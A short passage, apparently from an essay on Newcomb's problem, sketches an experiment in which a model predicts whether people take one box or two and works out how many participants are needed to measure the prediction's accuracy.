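A suitable experiment would be fairly simple. Researchers could interview people, have a model predict each person's choice, fill the boxes accordingly, and tell everyone how the predictions work before they choose. If participants split evenly between one and two boxes, and the researchers fill about half the boxes, the margin of error for the model's discrimination (two standard errors) is about 2/√n, where n is the number of participants. Four hundred people would be enough to detect a discrimination of 0.1. Detecting a discrimination of 0.001, the break-even point with the standard prizes, would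 take about four million.
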